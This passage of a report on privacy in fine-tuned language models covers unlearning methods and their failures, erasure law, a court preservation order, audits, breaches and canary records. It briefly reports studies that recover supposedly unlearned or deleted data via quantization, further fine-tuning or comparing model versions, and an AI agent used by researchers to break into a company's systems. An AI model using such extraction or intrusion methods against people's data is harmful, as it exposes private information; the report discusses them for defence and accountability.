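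(2*R* + 1) / (3*R*).

With five slices, the share is 11/15, or 73%. It never falls below two thirds, however many slices there are. Each saved checkpoint is also another model that may contain personal data.

The saving shrinks quickly when several people ask at once. If *k* records lie at random in *S* parts, the expected number of parts to retrain is about

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ).

With ten parts, deleting ten records means retraining 6.5 parts on average. Deleting 20 records means retraining 8.8, so the firm might as well retrain everything. Deleting the guesthouse owner's 40 conversations alone would affect nearly all ten parts. The firm can avoid this by keeping each customer's conversations together in one part.

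Ten models are also awkward to use because, as with the voting defence against poisoning, the firm can't easily combine ten written replies into one. It could instead split the file by subject, such as billing, deliveries or faults, and send each question to the adapter for that subject. But models tend to memorise more from smaller files, so this may make the remaining customers' details easier to extract. For the router firm, saving about $108 per request hardly justifies the trouble, and retraining the whole adapter is simpler.

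Testing the new model is probably the larger expense, since Cao and colleagues found that even a different random seed can noticeably change how often a model complies with harmful requests. The firm also needs a provider that still allows training. Microsoft's schedule allows it to end training on GPT-4.1 some months before it shuts down the fine-tuned models. A customer who receives a deletion request in between could delete the whole model but couldn't replace it with a cleaned version on the same base.

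### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the record. One common method is to train the model further to reduce

*L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget),

where the first term is the loss on data that the model should still know, the second is the loss on the data to forget, and λ sets the balance. This makes Dana Whitlock's address less probable while trying to preserve everything else. If λ is too high, the model's other answers get worse. If it is too low, her address stays within reach.

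Even when the model stops giving the address, it may still contain it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) stored the weights of unlearned models with only 4 bits each, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after compression. The researchers attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.51 and compression rounds both to 0.5, the change disappears.

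Further training can also undo unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books and fine-tuned it on general information about the series. The model could then reproduce passages from the books word for word.

The 2026 evidence on personal data is mixed. Unlearning worked well against the email-address attack by Li, Chen and colleagues, though only in fairly small models. Szep and colleagues tried penalizing models for learning names, but this backfired.

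Exact unlearning also has a weakness if someone kept the old model. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared models from before and after retraining and used the differences to extract the deleted data. In some cases, this doubled the extraction success rate. The router firm therefore has to delete the old adapter as well as train a new one.

Customers of hosted services have few ways to try approximate unlearning, because the services generally train models to give the answers in a file, not to avoid them. Preference fine-tuning comes closest, but the customer would have to upload a file containing Dana Whitlock's address again.

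### Who has to erase what

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a conditional right to have their data erased. Dana Whitlock can demand deletion if, for example, the firm no longer needs her data for its original purpose or never had a lawful basis for using it. The firm can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. It normally has one month to respond. If it erases the data, it must tell anyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

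These duties fall mainly on the router firm because it is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The provider, OpenAI, is normally a processor, which acts on the firm's instructions. If Dana Whitlock writes to OpenAI, it can redirect her to the firm but will not otherwise answer without the firm's written authorisation. The contract also makes the firm responsible for its own retention and deletion settings. If the firm opts in to data sharing, OpenAI also uses her data for its own purposes, which probably makes it a controller for that use.

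Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, instead advised authorities in Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

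A model that outputs Dana Whitlock's address when given her name and order number would be hard to call anonymous. The opinion deals mostly with unlawfully developed models and doesn't set out a procedure for individual erasure requests. But it confirms that authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data and, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

France's authority, the CNIL, gave more practical advice in February 2025. It expects companies to consider retraining if this isn't disproportionate, and accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify a refusal. Filtering the model's outputs is a possible fallback. A developer can make a strong case that it shouldn't have to retrain a general model for one person. Mistral AI warns that requests about its models' training face "technical limitations". The router firm would struggle to make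 the same case, because its adapter costs $120 to replace.

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as part of settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built from its users' photos. Everalbum had told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders bind the company that broke the rules and don't give Dana Whitlock a right to have her own data erased.

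California residents have a right to have their personal information deleted by many larger businesses, which must also tell their service providers to delete it. An amendment in effect since January 2025 specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This strengthens the argument that a deletion request covers a fine-tuned model, but the amendment doesn't specify whether the business must retrain the model, delete it or stop it from outputting the information.

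## What outside evidence shows about providers' conduct

If the router firm tells OpenAI to delete a training file, the file disappears from the firm's account. The firm has to trust that OpenAI also deletes it from its storage and backups, and that OpenAI never trained a general model on it. Courts, researchers, regulators and intruders have all produced evidence about how providers treat data, but nearly all of it concerns chatbot conversations rather than the files that businesses upload for fine-tuning.

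### What each kind of evidence can prove

A provider's own statement is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. It has some value because the FTC can bring a deception case against a US company that breaks a public privacy promise. A contract gives the customer an additional remedy, but the customer can use it only after discovering the violation, and a secret copy of a file leaves no trace in the customer's account.

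| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's statement | What the provider has told customers to expect | Whether its staff and software comply |
| Contract | What the customer can claim if the provider breaks a promise | Whether the provider has broken it |
| Security certificate | That an auditor checked certain controls | Everything outside the audit's scope |
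| Outside test | How the service behaved when someone tried it | Whatever testers can't reach, such as backups |
| Court record | What a company did, as told under oath or under a judge's order | Data that has no bearing on the lawsuit |
| Breach | That particular data existed and an outsider could reach it | How common such failures are |

The rows are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, but the order depends on the question. If a stolen archive contains a file that a customer deleted a year earlier, that one breach disproves the provider's promise of deletion, but ten years without a breach wouldn't prove that the provider keeps the promise.

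Outside tests have been the most useful evidence about fine-tuning services so far. Researchers used them to find the flaws in Google's storage permissions and to measure what OpenAI's safety checks miss. But testers work from a customer's account, so they can't see what the provider's own engineers do with a file.

### What a security audit examines

OpenAI reports that it has completed a SOC 2 audit of its controls for security and confidentiality. In a SOC 2 audit, a company describes its system and controls, such as requiring a manager's approval before an engineer can open customer data. An independent accounting firm then checks the controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses how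 the controls are designed on a single date. OpenAI has a Type 2 report, which also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

Auditors test many controls on a sample. Suppose OpenAI's deletion process fails for 2% of requests and the auditor examines 25 of them. The chance that the sample contains no failure is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%.

A clean report is therefore good evidence against widespread failure and weak evidence about the fate of one particular file.

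ISO 27001, the other common certificate, covers how a company manages information security. The certifying body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match, and reviews whether they work. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to AI.

Neither kind of audit tests for poisoned examples or measures what a model has memorised. Auditors don't normally search a provider's training data for customers' files either, although the provider could include its promise not to train on them among the controls the auditor tests. The router firm should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement. It should check which subcontractors the audit left out, what failures the auditor found, and whether the system description includes the fine-tuning service.

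### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting

In the best-documented case of a provider keeping data against its own rules, a court forced it to do so. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that it trained models on their articles and that people use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. In January 2025, they asked magistrate judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep all its output logs, and she refused.

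On 12 May, the news organisations renewed their request, arguing that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, granted it the next day. She ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She was concerned partly that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations.

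OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the news organisations had no evidence for this theory and that it made no sense for the API, whose customers can't choose individual log entries to delete. Wang kept the API under the order anyway, though she told a hearing in May that the order would not last forever and the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

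The table shows what the order covered, based on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and, for training files, the wording of the order.

| Product or data | Covered? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without Zero Data Retention | Yes |
| API endpoints used with Zero Data Retention | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| Training files | Not mentioned |

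OpenAI carried out the order by keeping the text of prompts and answers, which is separate from training files. Nothing in the order or in OpenAI's objection suggests that the order stopped customers from deleting training files. But it did cover conversations with fine-tuned models. If the router firm's chatbot had repeated Dana Whitlock's address to a caller on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted its log of the conversation by 1 July. Under the order, OpenAI would have had to keep the log, and neither the firm nor Dana Whitlock could have had it removed.

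OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the terms the two sides agreed in October. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to about 90 named websites, many of them small news sites. The exception depends on where a request came from, so a French user's conversation with a company's chatbot may have counted as American if the chatbot ran on a server in Ohio.

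In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data from April to September of that year, and that it would not hand the data over at that time. In December, it was fighting separate orders to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs (OpenAI, 2025). Those logs are consumer conversations, not business files.

The case shows that a court order can override a provider's promise to delete data. In its June objection, OpenAI called its commitments to API customers "ironclad" while explaining that the order prevented it from following its usual deletion rules. Its published policy had always made an exception for legal requirements, though few customers would have expected it to matter.

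The case is also some of the best outside evidence that OpenAI did delete conversations before the order. The plaintiffs sought the order because the logs were disappearing, and OpenAI would have taken a serious legal risk by hiding an archive from a federal court. However, this evidence covers chats and API logs and doesn't show what happened to deleted training files.

### Privacy policies for consumer chatbots

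Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI disclose about using people's chats. They collected 28 documents, consisting of each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the policies and help pages linked from it or from the chatbot. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and checked one another's work.

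The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker than for the others because its written policies didn't address the question, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users agreed, but it announced in August 2025 that it would train on them unless users opted out. It keeps chats for five years if users don't opt out and for 30 days if they do.

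The information was also hard to find. The researchers had to read six documents to learn how OpenAI used chats. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and addresses from chats before training on them. Other companies may do this too, but reading the policies can't reveal a practice that no policy mentions, or show whether a company follows the practices it describes.

None of this transfers directly to fine-tuning. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training, but they didn't study the terms for fine-tuning services. The user-uploaded files they discuss are chat attachments. The consumer rules would apply, however, if a support agent at the router firm pasted 200 lines of the training file into a personal chatbot account for help with formatting. The firm's fine-tuning contract wouldn't protect those lines.

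### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their most important models. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover how a company built its model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't.

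| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions and added companies, so the fall probably reflects both greater secrecy and harder questions. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, and still finished in the top group.

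Several indicators come close to the router firm's concerns. They cover whether a company names the products whose usage data it trains on, tells users about this, and publishes a policy on retention and deletion. OpenAI met the indicator on retention and deletion, and Anthropic did not. But no indicator specifically covers customers' training files, including how long the provider keeps them and who can open them. The index also doesn't score Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks AI, all of which have sold fine-tuning.

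A transparency score indicates how much a customer can learn before signing a contract, but a high score doesn't mean the company behaves well. For example, a company could earn the point for its retention policy by announcing that it keeps everything for 20 years.

A newer study also focuses on models in use. For its 2026 transparency report, the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 model providers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Among other things, the group tracked whether providers share usage information and report incidents and policy violations. An incident report could reveal misuse of a training file only if the provider noticed the misuse and chose to publish it.

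### Regulators

A regulator can demand internal records that researchers never see, so an enforcement case can prove more than a study of policies. But the FTC's orders to delete models, such as those against Everalbum and WW International, didn't involve large developers of language models. King and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agency had not yet taken action against such a developer for violating privacy.

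FTC staff warned in January 2024 that companies selling access to models must keep their promises to business customers, including promises not to train on the customers' data. The warning makes clear that the agency considers breaking such promises illegal, but the staff did not accuse any company of doing so.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its handling of personal data for ChatGPT, and OpenAI challenged the fine. The case concerned a consumer product and the data used to train general models, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI treats files that businesses upload to fine-tune private models.

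### Breaches

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The database held more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories and secret keys. The exposure showed that DeepSeek stored this material as readable text and had not secured it, which no privacy policy would have revealed.

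A breach that November affected OpenAI's business customers more directly. An attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a contractor that analysed visits to OpenAI's website for API customers. OpenAI told customers that the data included names, email addresses and account identifiers but no API requests, passwords or keys. An analytics contractor would have had no reason to hold training files. But an attacker can use these details to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI, and an employee who believes it may give the attacker access to the training files.

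In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that outside researchers had got into its internal systems. The group, Cathedral, used an AI agent to find a way in within 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). It reached some data in Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

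Anthropic also said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. This assurance is stronger than an ordinary statement about security because Cathedral knows what it found and could contradict Anthropic. But it covers only this intrusion. A criminal who used another route and had no intention of reporting it might have gone further.

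### A discovery that outsiders can't trace

A scientific dispute this autumn raised the question of whether a provider had benefited from what a customer typed. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found an unusual system in viral DNA with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA data for 21 hours.

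Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the result. He had kept unpublished analyses and dissertation drafts in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN his work described "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account implies.

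Anthropic responded that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them, The New York Times reported in September. If both statements are true, Mestre's chats can't have contributed through training or through the biology team. But the first statement is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' description of Anthropic's policy, which is to train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic may have meant only the models or the data used in this project. Mestre may also have opted out or had a type of account that the policy doesn't cover. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

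Anthropic has published some evidence about the search. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA and noticed the repeats. The transcripts support the claim that the model spotted the pattern during the search, but they can't rule out that earlier training had made it more likely to look there. Anthropic also supplied both the claim and the transcripts.

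Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. Earlier studies had already identified one of the system's main parts, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and two groups searching related data could well notice the same thing beside it. An independent examiner would need Mestre's dated drafts to settle the matter, along with Anthropic's records of what Claude was trained on and who opened his conversations.

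The dispute concerns chats, not a training file, but a fine-tuning customer would have the same difficulty. If a rival launched a product based on ideas in the router firm's support data, the firm could point to the resemblance but could not trace how it arose.

### What the silence about training files is worth

None of the court records, studies, enforcement cases or breaches described here shows a provider misusing a customer's training file. How reassuring that is depends on how likely misuse would be to come to light. Let *m* be the probability, before considering the silence, that a provider has misused such files, and *d* the probability that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the probability of misuse is

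*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

Suppose the prior probability of misuse, *m*, is 10%. If misuse had a 90% chance of coming to light, the absence of any reports would lower the probability to about 1%. If the chance were only 20%, the probability would fall only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to reality because customers can't see inside the provider's systems, the transparency studies don't cover training files, and the largest court case concerned other data.

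There are better reasons to think that deliberate misuse is rare. Providers earn a great deal of money from businesses that would leave if they learned of misuse, and many employees would have to keep it secret. These reasons don't apply to accidents. An engineer could copy files into the wrong folder, or a deletion job could skip a backup, without anyone at the provider knowing.

The router firm can improve its chances of noticing that its file was used for training by planting secrets in it, such as long random reference numbers for 20 invented customers. When the provider releases a new general model, the firm can prompt the model with each invented name and check whether it continues with the right number. One correct answer would be strong evidence that the file, or a copy of it, had reached the training data.

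Twenty failures would prove much less. If a model trained on the file had a 10% chance of retaining each number, all 20 would fail 12% of the time. At 1%, which may be more realistic for a line used once to train a huge model, all 20 would fail 82% of the time.
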